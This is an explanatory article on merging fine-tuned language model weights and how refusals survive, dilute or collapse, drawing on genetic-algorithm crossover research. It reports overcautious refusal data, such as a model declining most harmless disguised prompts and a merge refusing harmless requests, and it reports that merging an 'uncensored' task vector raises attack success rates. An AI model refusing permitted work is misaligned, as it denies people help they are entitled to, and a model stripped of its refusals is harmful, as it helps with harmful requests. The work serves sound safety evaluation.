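# What Happens to Refusals When Fine-Tuned Model Weights Are Recombined

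## Fine-tuning, refusals and the ways of combining models

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks into one, usually without further training. It spread once developers began to publish language models whose weights anyone can download, change and republish. Public repositories now hold tens of thousands of merged models, according to *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Large developers also merge models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes one stage of a reasoning model as a weighted average of the models from two training runs with different learning rates.

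Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. People who merge models usually have a different goal, such as making one model that is good at both mathematics and Japanese. But refusal behavior is stored in the same set of weights as those skills, and only testing can show whether the merged model still refuses harmful requests.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safety tuning

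A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them layer after layer, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

Pretraining starts with random weights. A program runs the network over a huge body of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The main run for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 covered 5.93 trillion tokens. The resulting model is good at continuing text, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

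Fine-tuning continues training from those weights on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the low-rank adapter, which takes fewer resources. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the thin side of $B$ and $A$) of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model. After training, one can multiply out $BA$ and add it to $W_0$ permanently, so an adapter can be merged like any other change to the weights.

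Safety tuning is fine-tuning in which some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. It doesn't need many of these examples. In the first fine-tuning stage of the 7B Olmo 3 reasoning model, about 90,000 of 2.27 million prompts came from safety collections. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones. Developers usually follow this with preference tuning, which raises the probability of the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

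*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect at each training stage of Olmo 3 7B. The raw pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The chat version did so for 3.0% after its first fine-tuning stage and 3.9% at the end of training. Nearly all of the change came from that first stage, in which the model learns to imitate examples, and preference tuning undid a little of it. The raw model did not necessarily refuse the other 61% of prompts, since a rambling continuation would not count as unsafe either.

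### The task vector and the general merge

Fine-tuning leaves behind a second list of weights, as long as the first. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted one from the other and called the difference a task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and the base is the model before fine-tuning. Their experiments with GPT-2 Large, an early language model without safety tuning, show that such a vector can encode a behaviour. Fine-tuning the model on toxic internet comments raised the toxic share of its output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting that task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, with little damage to the model's general ability to predict text. A random vector of the same size changed nothing.

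The general merge adds several task vectors to one base, each multiplied by its own merge coefficient $\lambda$:

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_1\tau_1 + \lambda_2\tau_2 + \dots + \lambda_N\tau_N$$

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses this form. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler version with a single coefficient for all parents. A made-up network with three weights and two parents is enough to show what happens.

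| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Parent A | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Parent B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Task vector of A | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Task vector of B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Child, both coefficients 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Child, both coefficients 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

The last row is also the plain average of the two parents. That holds in general: averaging $N$ parents is the merge in which every coefficient is $1/N$. Only A moved the first weight and only B moved the second, so with coefficients of 1 the child gets both changes whole. On the third weight the parents pull in opposite directions and partly cancel. (Some methods trim small changes, or let the parents vote on the sign, before adding.)

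With coefficients of 0.5, the second weight changes by only half as much as it did in B's training. If that change helped make B refuse, the child has only half of it. This doesn't necessarily halve the refusal behaviour, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights.

Weight arithmetic requires parent models with the same architecture and, in practice, the same pretrained starting point. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call this shared starting point the single most important condition for merging by linear interpolation.

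### Four words from genetics

In animals and plants, crossover happens when egg and sperm cells form. Two matching chromosomes line up and exchange stretches, so the offspring inherits a mix of the two. Here, crossover means any operation that builds a child model's weights from those of two or more parents, whether it picks one parent's value for each weight or blends the values. Blending has no close counterpart in the biological process, where each stretch comes from one chromosome or the other.

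Mutation is a change in DNA that neither parent carried, such as a copying error. The nearest equivalent for model weights is random noise. Further training also counts, because the change it makes doesn't come from another parent model.

An evolutionary search over models imitates natural selection, using a score called a fitness function to decide which models to keep. Latif and colleagues use mutation and selection to repair a model's safety. They make 30 copies of the model, add random noise to each copy's weights, score each copy's answers, and move the original weights towards the noise that scored well. Their score rewards both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. A search that scored only mathematics would not select for either behaviour.

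Linkage is the tendency of genes close together on a chromosome to be inherited together, because crossover seldom separates them. A network's weights are also stored in order, but neighbouring weights don't necessarily work together. It is therefore more useful to ask whether traits are linked, that is, whether a child model that takes the weights behind one skill also tends to keep the refusals or lose them.

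### Counting refusals

The usual test uses a fixed set of harmful prompts. Ma and colleagues, for example, take 400 from HarmBench, a widely used collection, and give each to the model without rewording it. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. A fixed list cannot adapt to the model, so a good score is only weak evidence that the model would resist someone who keeps rewording a request.

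*Olmo 3* treats refusal accuracy as 100% minus the attack success rate. This is a reasonable shortcut for a working model, but it is riskier for merged models because a damaged one may produce gibberish or nothing, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Latif and colleagues make the same point about missing answers. Partial refusals also fall in between. In an annotation exercise in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), agreement was 97% on clear refusals and 49% on partial ones.

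Tens of thousands of responses are too many to check for refusals by hand. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three automated alternatives: searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", using a small classifier trained to spot refusals, or instructing a general language model to judge the responses.

Keyword search takes little compute but misses many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checks it against human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The search was right 77.5% of the time and missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly ones in indirect language. GPT-4o as a judge was right 94.0% of the time. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap: phrase matching agreed with people 90.0% of the time and a trained classifier 96.3%. The weakness matters for merging in particular because a merge can change how a model words things, and a keyword count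 would then fall even if the merged model declined exactly the same requests as its parent.

Model judges also make mistakes. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that human reviewers found a substantive answer in 136 of 500 responses that a small model judge had labelled as refusals. That work concerns cultural knowledge, so the rate may differ for harmful requests.

Judging harm is even harder than judging refusal. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) gives the same 1,040 responses to eight evaluators, whose attack success rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%. The rate based on human labels is 4.6%. One of the eight, OpenAI's moderation tool, missed 35 of the 48 responses that people had labelled as harmful and flagged 45 others. Its overall rate of 5.6% is therefore close to the human rate even though most of the responses it flagged were the wrong ones. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) finds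 similarly low agreement among seven safety judges, about 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Ma and colleagues deal with this by counting an attack as successful only if two judges both label the response unsafe. That rule agreed with their hand labels on 84% of a sample of 100, so a difference of a few points between two papers that used different judges means very little. Comparing parent and child models under the same judge is much more reliable.

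### The model that refuses everything

A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has a refusal rate of 100% and an attack success rate of zero, so it is perfectly safe on both measures. It is also useless, which can be seen from its score of zero on benign compliance, the share of harmless requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test for overcautious refusals. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For example, an overcautious model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

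Real models come close to the caricature on some prompts. *Olmo 3* reports that K2-V2, a 70-billion-weight chat model, refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a set of elaborately disguised requests, and answered only 5.7% of the harmless prompts written in the same style. It scored 87.9 on XSTest, so it does not refuse everything, and its refusals on WildJailbreak seem to depend more on the disguise than on the request.

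Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) report both numbers for merges in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They started with Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model that already refused some jailbreak prompts (harmful requests written to get round a refusal). They trained one copy to refuse jailbreaks and another to grade how harmful a medical prompt is, then merged the two with equal weight.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts not refused (%) |
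|---|---|---|
| Base | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Refusal parent | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Harm-grading parent | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Child, plain average | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Child, random dropping and sign vote | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Judged only by refusals, the last child is the best merge, but it also refuses the most harmless requests. Benign compliance can be misleading too. The harm-grading parent scored a perfect 100, but it was trained to output grades, which don't count as refusals, so its score probably isn't evidence of helpfulness. Ma and colleagues similarly warn that a merge that has lost its abilities can look safe because it refuses everything, so they report a mathematics score next to every safety score.

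### Refusal in the base, or in one parent

The merge formula adds the base weights once, unscaled, and multiplies only the task vectors by coefficients. How merging affects refusals therefore depends heavily on whether they are encoded in the base weights or in a task vector.

If the base model was already safety-tuned, every parent started with its refusal behavior, and so does the merged model, because the merging coefficients don't dilute it. Refusals can still fail, but only if the task vectors disrupt them, either by accident or because someone trained a parent to stop refusing.

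Instruct models differ in how often they refuse harmful requests before they are fine-tuned or merged, so the word "instruct" in a model's name is no evidence that it refuses much. Among the bases that Ma and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 17% of the fixed prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20% and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to 48%. On another benchmark, in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the same Mistral model complied with roughly 70% of harmful requests.

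If the refusals are in one parent's task vector, the coefficient multiplies them along with everything else in that vector, and the other parents' vectors may counteract them. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained five parents from one Qwen 3.5 model, one for safety and the rest for skills such as mathematics and code. A plain average of the five multiplies the safety vector by one fifth. Any refusals in the starting model would add to those from the safety vector, and separating the two sources requires the base model's own refusal rate, such as the 28.7% for Gemma.

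The choice of base in the subtraction can also move refusals from one side of the formula to the other. Take a raw pretrained model and let $s$ be the change that safety tuning makes to its weights. Two people fine-tune the resulting chat model, and their parents differ from it by $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. Someone who merges them but subtracts the raw model gets the task vectors $s + \tau_1$ and $s + \tau_2$, and the child is

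$$\theta_{\text{raw}} + (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)\,s + \lambda_1\tau_1 + \lambda_2\tau_2$$

When two fine-tuned models are merged by plain averaging, the coefficients add up to 1 and the merged model keeps all of the safety change $s$. With coefficients of 0.3 each it keeps 60% of $s$, and with coefficients of 1 each it gets twice $s$. These figures apply when the researchers subtract the base model. If they subtract the chat model instead, all three merged models keep $s$ unchanged. A merge coefficient therefore means little for refusals unless the reader knows which model was subtracted.

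## Why crossover damages unrelated networks and works on related ones

Researchers were crossing neural networks in the 1980s, and some later gave it up because the offspring were so much worse than their parents. Much the same arithmetic now produces merged language models that work. The main difference is that the early experimenters crossed networks that had started from different random weights, while people who merge language models nearly always use relatives of one base model.

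Research on crossover has tested only whether a child network works, which it must do before its refusals are worth counting. The studies scored networks on tasks such as recognising digits, balancing poles and solving maths problems, and none measured whether a child declines harmful requests.

### Three crossover operators

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, lets the better ones produce children, and repeats this for many generations. The simplest way to use one on networks of the same shape is to write each network's weights as a list. Let parent A's weights be $a_1, \dots, a_m$, parent B's $b_1, \dots, b_m$ and the child's $c_1, \dots, c_m$.

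One-point crossover picks a random position $k$ between 1 and $m-1$. The child takes everything up to that position from A and the rest from B:

$$c_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } i \le k \\ b_i & \text{if } i > k \end{cases}$$

*A Hybrid Genetic-Hierarchical Algorithm for the Quadratic Assignment Problem*, which is about a planning problem and has nothing to do with networks, lists this among the most popular operators. Uniform crossover tosses a fair coin for every weight:

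$$c_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{with probability } 1/2 \\ b_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Arithmetic crossover blends the two values:

$$c_i = (1-t)\,a_i + t\,b_i$$

*Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (Uriot and Izzo, 2020) tests this last operator with $t$ between −0.25 and 1.25. Values below 0 or above 1 place the child's weights beyond one of the parents instead of between them.

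The parents in the earlier three-weight example were (0.70, −0.20, 0.00) and (0.50, 0.10, 0.30). One-point crossover after the first weight gives (0.70, 0.10, 0.30). Uniform crossover might give (0.50, −0.20, 0.30), and arithmetic crossover with $t = 0.5$ gives the average, (0.60, −0.05, 0.15). In terms of task vectors, arithmetic crossover is a merge with coefficients $1-t$ and $t$. Because these sum to 1, the base weights cancel. Arithmetic crossover can therefore average any two networks of the same shape, even if they don't share a base, though the resulting network may be useless.

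### Equal networks with different weights

A neuron multiplies each input by an incoming weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Hidden neurons are the ones between the network's input and output, and their order within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's list of weights but not its output, because the next layer still receives the same totals.

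Averaging two parent networks that each work perfectly can produce a useless one, even when each parent has only two hidden neurons. Suppose a network should return the absolute value of a number, so 3 for both 3 and −3, and each hidden neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One neuron has to handle the positive inputs and the other the negative ones.

| | Into neuron 1 | Into neuron 2 | Out of neuron 1 | Out of neuron 2 | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
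|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Parent B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Child, plain average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Child, one-point after the first weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Parent B is parent A with the neurons in the opposite order, and both networks always give the correct output. Averaging them cancels the incoming weights, so the child outputs 0 for every input. The one-point child, cut after the first weight, has two neurons for positive numbers and none for negative ones. A cut after the second or third weight does no harm, because both incoming weights then come from parent A. Uniform crossover fails more often, because half of its children get one incoming weight from each parent and end up with two copies of the same neuron. The other half get both incoming weights from the same parent and work.

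Researchers call this the competing conventions problem, or the permutation problem. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) illustrate it in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* with three hidden neurons. Crossing [A, B, C] with [C, B, A] can produce [C, B, C], which has lost a third of what both parents had. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ possible orders ($1 \times 2 \times \dots \times n$). Uriot and Izzo write that a network with $D$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each has $(n!)^D$ equivalent versions, a figure they credit to earlier work by Thierens. One of the networks they tested had three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, which allows about $10^{474}$ equivalent versions. Two training runs that start from different random weights are very unlikely to end up with their neurons in the same order.

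Crossover can also do damage by separating weights that are useful only together, even when the neurons match. Potter, in *A Genetic Cascade-Correlation Learning Algorithm*, attributes the poor performance of children in early experiments to this separation, which mismatched neurons make worse. Qiao (2023), in *Modularity based linkage model for neuroevolution*, estimated which weights depend on one another, grouped them, and had the child inherit each group whole. On parity tasks, where a network must tell whether a string of 8 or 10 bits contains an odd number of ones, crossover succeeded more often with these groups, and the networks performed better.

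### Dropping crossover, or lining up the neurons first

One response was to evolve networks by mutation alone. Angeline and colleagues built such a system in the 1990s, and Stanley and Miikkulainen quote their conclusion that "the prospect of evolving connectionist networks with crossover appears limited in general". Uriot and Izzo mention a later mutation-only genetic algorithm that evolved a network of more than four million weights and got competitive results on Atari games.

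Others kept crossover but tried to match the neurons first. Montana and Davis made an early attempt in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms* (1989), using networks that classified sonar images. They matched the two parents' neurons by comparing how they responded to the same inputs. They also tried passing on all of a neuron's incoming weights as one block, but *Evolutionary Algorithms for Neural Network Design and Training* (Branke, 1995) reports that this made no significant difference compared with crossing single weights. The reason may be that, as in the two-neuron example, keeping each neuron whole doesn't help if the child gets the same neuron twice.

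Thierens proposed sorting the neurons of every network by their biases (a bias is a constant that a neuron adds to the weighted sum of its inputs). This gives each network one standard order, but two neurons with similar biases may have quite different functions.

Stanley and Miikkulainen avoided the comparison by recording where each connection came from. Their algorithm, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), starts from networks without hidden neurons and adds neurons and connections by mutation. Every new connection gets a serial number, which all its descendants inherit. To cross two networks, NEAT pairs up the connections that have the same number and takes one of each pair at random. If only one parent has a connection, the child inherits it only if that parent has the higher score. Stanley and Miikkulainen point out that living things face the same difficulty, and that in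 the bacterium *E. coli* a protein lines up the matching genes of two genomes before they exchange any.

The test was to balance two poles on a moving cart. Over 120 runs of each version, NEAT evaluated an average of 3,600 networks before finding a solution when it used crossover, and 5,557 when it didn't. Crossover reduced the number of evaluations by about a third because NEAT could use the serial numbers to match corresponding parts.

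Networks from separate training runs have no such records, so Uriot and Izzo went back to comparing responses. They fed the same batch of images to both parents and recorded every neuron's output. Before blending the weights, they reordered the neurons so that those with strongly correlated outputs were in the same position in both networks. They tried matching neurons by pairwise correlation and by canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of neurons in the two networks that vary together. For each of two image collections, they trained 400 networks starting from different random weights and formed 200 pairs.

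On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the parents classified about 40% of images correctly. Averaging two parents' weights without alignment reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing, while aligning them first by canonical correlation gave 25%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, alignment by plain correlation worked better, and the error stayed very low at every mix of the two parents.

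Differences in neuron order therefore seem to explain most of the damage on the easy task but only part of it on the harder one, where the aligned child was still 15 points below its parents. Uriot and Izzo note that some neurons have no counterpart because the other network never learned that feature, and reordering cannot fix this. Their networks were small and weak even for 2020, so the size of the effect may differ in language models.

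### Parents with a common ancestor

In practice, crossover often did less harm than the theory suggests. Froese and Spier (2008), in *Convergence and Crossover*, cite two earlier experimental studies that found no significant damage from competing conventions. They attribute this to the networks in a genetic algorithm soon becoming related. A few good networks produce most of the children, so after some generations the whole population descends from them and has inherited one order of neurons. The parents are then so alike that a child can't differ much from either. Their own experiments, with small networks trained to diagnose breast cancer and diabetes, supported this. They expect more damage in very large populations, or when the algorithm deliberately keeps its population varied.

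Models fine-tuned from the same base are related in the same sense. Fine-tuning moves every weight in small steps from its value in the base, and no step swaps two neurons. To reorder the neurons, training would have to pass through many weight settings that perform badly, and each step tends to move away from those. The hundredth neuron in a given layer of parent A therefore comes from the same base neuron as the hundredth in that layer of parent B, and the two usually still do similar jobs. This means a neuron's position can be used to match neurons between the parents, as the serial number is used to match genes in NEAT.

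To check how compatible two parents are, one can compute the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) at points along the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the height of the bump on the way:

$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0 \le t \le 1}\Big[L\big((1-t)\theta_A + t\theta_B\big) - (1-t)L(\theta_A) - tL(\theta_B)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the parents' weights. If the barrier is close to zero, the two models are linearly connected. The two-neuron parents are clearly not linearly connected. For an input of 3, the interpolated network's output falls from 3 to 1.5 a quarter of the way along the line and to 0 halfway, then climbs back to 3. Uriot and Izzo cite work by Goodfellow and colleagues that found the loss rises dramatically between full-sized networks trained from different random weights.

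For fine-tuned relatives, much of the evidence comes from the merges themselves. A plain average of two models is the midpoint of the line between their weights, so each average that works shows that the loss is still fairly low there. Examples include the Olmo 3 developers' average of two training runs and Choudhary and colleagues' equal-weight merge of two Gemma models. The Gemma merge refused far more of the jailbreak prompts than of the harmless ones, which a broken network would be very unlikely to do.

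This evidence is weaker than a systematic survey of barriers, because people are more likely to publish merges that worked. A low loss also applies only to the data it was measured on, so the loss on maths problems can stay flat along the whole line while the refusal rate changes a great deal.

Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) write in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* that even models with a common base become impractical to merge once long, divergent training has taken them far from it. They suspect that the models' internal representations no longer match by then, but there is no standard measure of compatibility that would show this before the merge.

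### M2N2: a movable boundary and matched parents

Abrantes and colleagues, who work at the company Sakana AI, built an evolutionary search around crossover and called it M2N2, short for Model Merging of Natural Niches. Earlier searches divided the weights into fixed groups, usually layers, and looked for the best coefficient for each group. M2N2 lets the boundary move. It keeps an archive of models, picks two of them, and draws a random split point $s$ in the weight list and a random mixing ratio $w$. The child is

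$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \Big[\,f_w\big(\theta_A^{<s},\, \theta_B^{<s}\big),\; f_{1-w}\big(\theta_A^{\ge s},\, \theta_B^{\ge s}\big)\Big]$$

where $f_w$ blends two stretches of weights, from all A at $w = 0$ to all B at $w = 1$. With $w = 0$ this is one-point crossover. With $w = 0.5$ both sides get the same even blend and the split makes no difference. At $w = 0.2$ the child is mostly A before the split and mostly B after it. If the child scores better than the worst model in the archive, it takes that model's place and can become a parent in turn, so later children can have many boundaries in places that nobody chose in advance.

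The blend $f_w$ follows an arc between the two lists of weights (spherical linear interpolation), while arithmetic crossover follows a straight line. If two models have moved only a little from the same base, their lists of weights point in almost the same direction, so the arc and the line nearly coincide.

M2N2 also chooses which parents to pair. It draws the first by its own score and the second by how well it makes up for the first one's weaknesses. This attraction score is

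$$g(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \sum_j \frac{c_j}{z_j + \epsilon}\,\max\big(s_j(\theta_B) - s_j(\theta_A),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s_j$ is a model's score on training example $j$, $z_j$ is the archive's total score on that example, $c_j$ is the credit available for it, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Only examples on which B beats A count, and they count for more if few other models can solve them. The fitness function divides credit in a similar way. If ten models solve an example, each gets about a tenth of the credit, but a model that solves it alone gets nearly all of it, so a specialist can survive with a mediocre overall record.

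An experiment that started from random weights shows why specialists need protection. Abrantes and colleagues evolved small digit classifiers of 19,210 weights, using random noise as the mutation. An ordinary genetic algorithm with crossover was ahead of the same algorithm without it until about step 12,000, then settled on a worse solution. A blend lies between its parents, so crossover makes the population more uniform, and crossing two near-copies only gives another near-copy. In the ordinary algorithm, the models' answers became more alike over time, and more sharply so with crossover. M2N2 kept its archive varied for longer and ended well ahead of the other methods that use merging. When the experimenters gradually weakened the competition for credit, M2N2 also settled earlier and on worse solutions.

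This finding is consistent with Froese and Spier's explanation that crossover is safe because the parents have become alike. The two concern different kinds of likeness. Crossover needs parents whose neurons correspond, and it can improve on them only if they are good at different things. Models fine-tuned from the same base for different specialities meet both conditions. The digit classifiers started from unrelated random weights, so they initially lacked matching neurons, but a few ancestors probably soon took over the archive and passed on their neuron order. Abrantes and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that evolution would keep models compatible because a model that no longer merges well leaves no useful children.

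Next they crossed WizardMath, which specialises in maths, with AgentEvol, which is good at tasks such as finding a product in a simulated web shop. Both are language models built on Llama-2-7B. They left out mutation because random changes do not work well on models of this size. They gave each method 1,000 evaluations and averaged the scores over three runs.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Shopping (WebShop) | Average |
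|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Child, M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Child, M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| Child, M2N2 without split point | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Child, ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| Child, one coefficient per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

Every child could do both tasks, while neither parent could do both well, but each child lost some of its parents' ability. The M2N2 child had the best average but lost almost half of the maths score. The child with one coefficient for each of the 32 layers was better at maths and much worse at shopping. The split point added about 2.3 points to the average. Attraction added less than half a point, which is within the variation between runs. The digit experiments are stronger evidence for attraction, because it clearly helped there when the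 search began with two trained specialists.

The last experiment crossed four image generators with the same architecture, three trained mainly on English prompts and one on Japanese. Abrantes and colleagues gave the attention layers (which relate parts of the input to one another) their own split points, and compared this to the division of DNA into chromosomes. The search scored only images made from Japanese captions. On that measure the child reached 84.9%, slightly above the best parent's 84.0%.

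The child could also still follow English prompts. The experimenters took 100 Japanese captions with their English translations and compared the two images each model made from each pair. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the child averaged 0.79, the Japanese parent 0.70 and the others less than 0.59. The child kept this skill even though the search never scored it, but conditions were favourable because three of the four parents had the skill and drawing a bicycle probably uses many of the same weights for a caption in either language.

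## Averaging: when refusals are kept, diluted or restored

The simplest way to merge models derived from the same base model is to average their weights. Developers also use averaging to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. They blend the fine-tuned model with its safer original, or add back the weight changes that safety tuning made.

### Base weights count once, task vectors count 1/N

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) gives the plain average of $N$ parents without any mention of a base:

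$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i$$

But each parent is the base plus its own task vector, so $\theta_i = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_i$, and therefore

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(N\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_i\Big) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_i$$

Averaging $N$ models fine-tuned from the same base adds up $N$ copies of the base, each divided by $N$, which gives back one full base. Any safety tuning in the base therefore keeps a weight of one, however many parents are merged. When a parent was trained to refuse during its own fine-tuning, the average includes only half of that change in a merge of two models and a tenth in a merge of ten.

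The combined change shrinks too, though more slowly. Task vectors from different kinds of training are often nearly perpendicular. Choudhary and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.011 between their two task vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If $N$ task vectors are perpendicular and all have length $L$, their average has length $L/\sqrt{N}$. Averaging nine such parents therefore produces a child a third as far from the base as each parent.

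Averaging helps preserve refusals that are already in the base model, because it reduces the changes that fine-tuning made around them. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models. One of their methods, Model Stock, moves the average closer to the base when the fine-tunes' changes differ more in direction. The resulting models stayed very close to the base in both weights and test scores. The study did not test refusals, but a merged model that close to a safety-tuned base would probably refuse much as the base does.

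A weight of one doesn't fully protect the base's refusals. The weights that produce a refusal act on the outputs of earlier layers, and a task vector can change those outputs. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, traced a case of this in Llama-2-7B-Chat after medical fine-tuning. They computed a refusal direction, the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and measured how strongly one layer pushes along it. That layer pushed about a quarter less after fine-tuning. Almost none of the loss came from changes to the layer's own weights, so most of it must have come from earlier layers.

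### Why refusals need not fall in proportion

A model either refuses a request or answers it (leaving partial refusals aside), so its tendency to refuse can weaken a little without changing its response, but slightly more weakening may turn a refusal into an answer. For example, a hypothetical model might have an internal refusal score and refuse a harmful request only if the score is high enough for that request. Out of ten harmful requests, nine need a score of at least 4, and one that is better disguised needs 9. The safety-tuned parent scores 10 on all of them.

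In the first version of the example, the whole score comes from that parent's task vector. In the second, the base supplies 2 points and the task vector adds 8. The other parents add nothing to the score.

| Parents averaged | Score, nothing from the base | Requests refused | Score, 2 points from the base | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 of 10 | 6 | 9 of 10 |
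| 3 | 3.3 | 0 of 10 | 4.7 | 9 of 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 of 10 | 3.6 | 0 of 10 |

In this simplified model, halving the task vector removes one refusal in ten, and cutting it to a third removes all of them unless the base model contributes a little to the refusal score. Real networks have no single score that rises in step with the coefficient, but experiments have found both a similar range where refusals barely change and a similar sudden drop.

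*DisTaC* (2025) scaled the task vectors of image classifiers on eight tasks. Coefficients below 1 barely changed accuracy and often improved it slightly, while coefficients above 1 quickly reduced it. *The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng et al., 2025) blended Qwen3 models that answer directly with versions that reason at length first. In some ranges, a slight change in the proportions caused a large shift in behaviour. Neither experiment involved refusals.

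In Choudhary and colleagues' merge, the plain average of the two parents refused 81.1% of the jailbreak prompts, well above the midpoint of the parents' own rates, about 44%. They attribute this to the refusal parent's task vector, which was larger than the other parent's in every layer and so still outweighed it when both were halved. The other parent's skill at grading harm suffered as a result, with an accuracy of at most 12.9% in all four of their merges.

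The drop can be steep when more parents are averaged. In *MIN-Merging* (2025), plain averages had an accuracy of 79.7% on their parents' own tasks with two parents, 62.7% with three, 36.9% with four and 15.6% with seven. Refusals can also fall. When Kozodoi and colleagues averaged their safety parent with four others, the child refused at most about a quarter of the harmful requests.

### A grid of 120 merges

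Ma and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of how merging affects refusals already in the base. They merged each of three chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, separately with two other models. One was a maths model they trained with a low-rank adapter. The other was a public "uncensored" model, whose maker had edited the weights to remove refusals. Using four merging methods and five coefficients, they produced 120 merged models and tested each on the same 400 harmful prompts.

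Every child in the grid has the form $\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\tau$, where $\tau$ is a single task vector. The table gives attack success rates in percent for task arithmetic, which applies this formula without trimming or dropping.

| Base and second parent | Base alone | λ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
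| Qwen, uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama, maths | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama, uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral, maths | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
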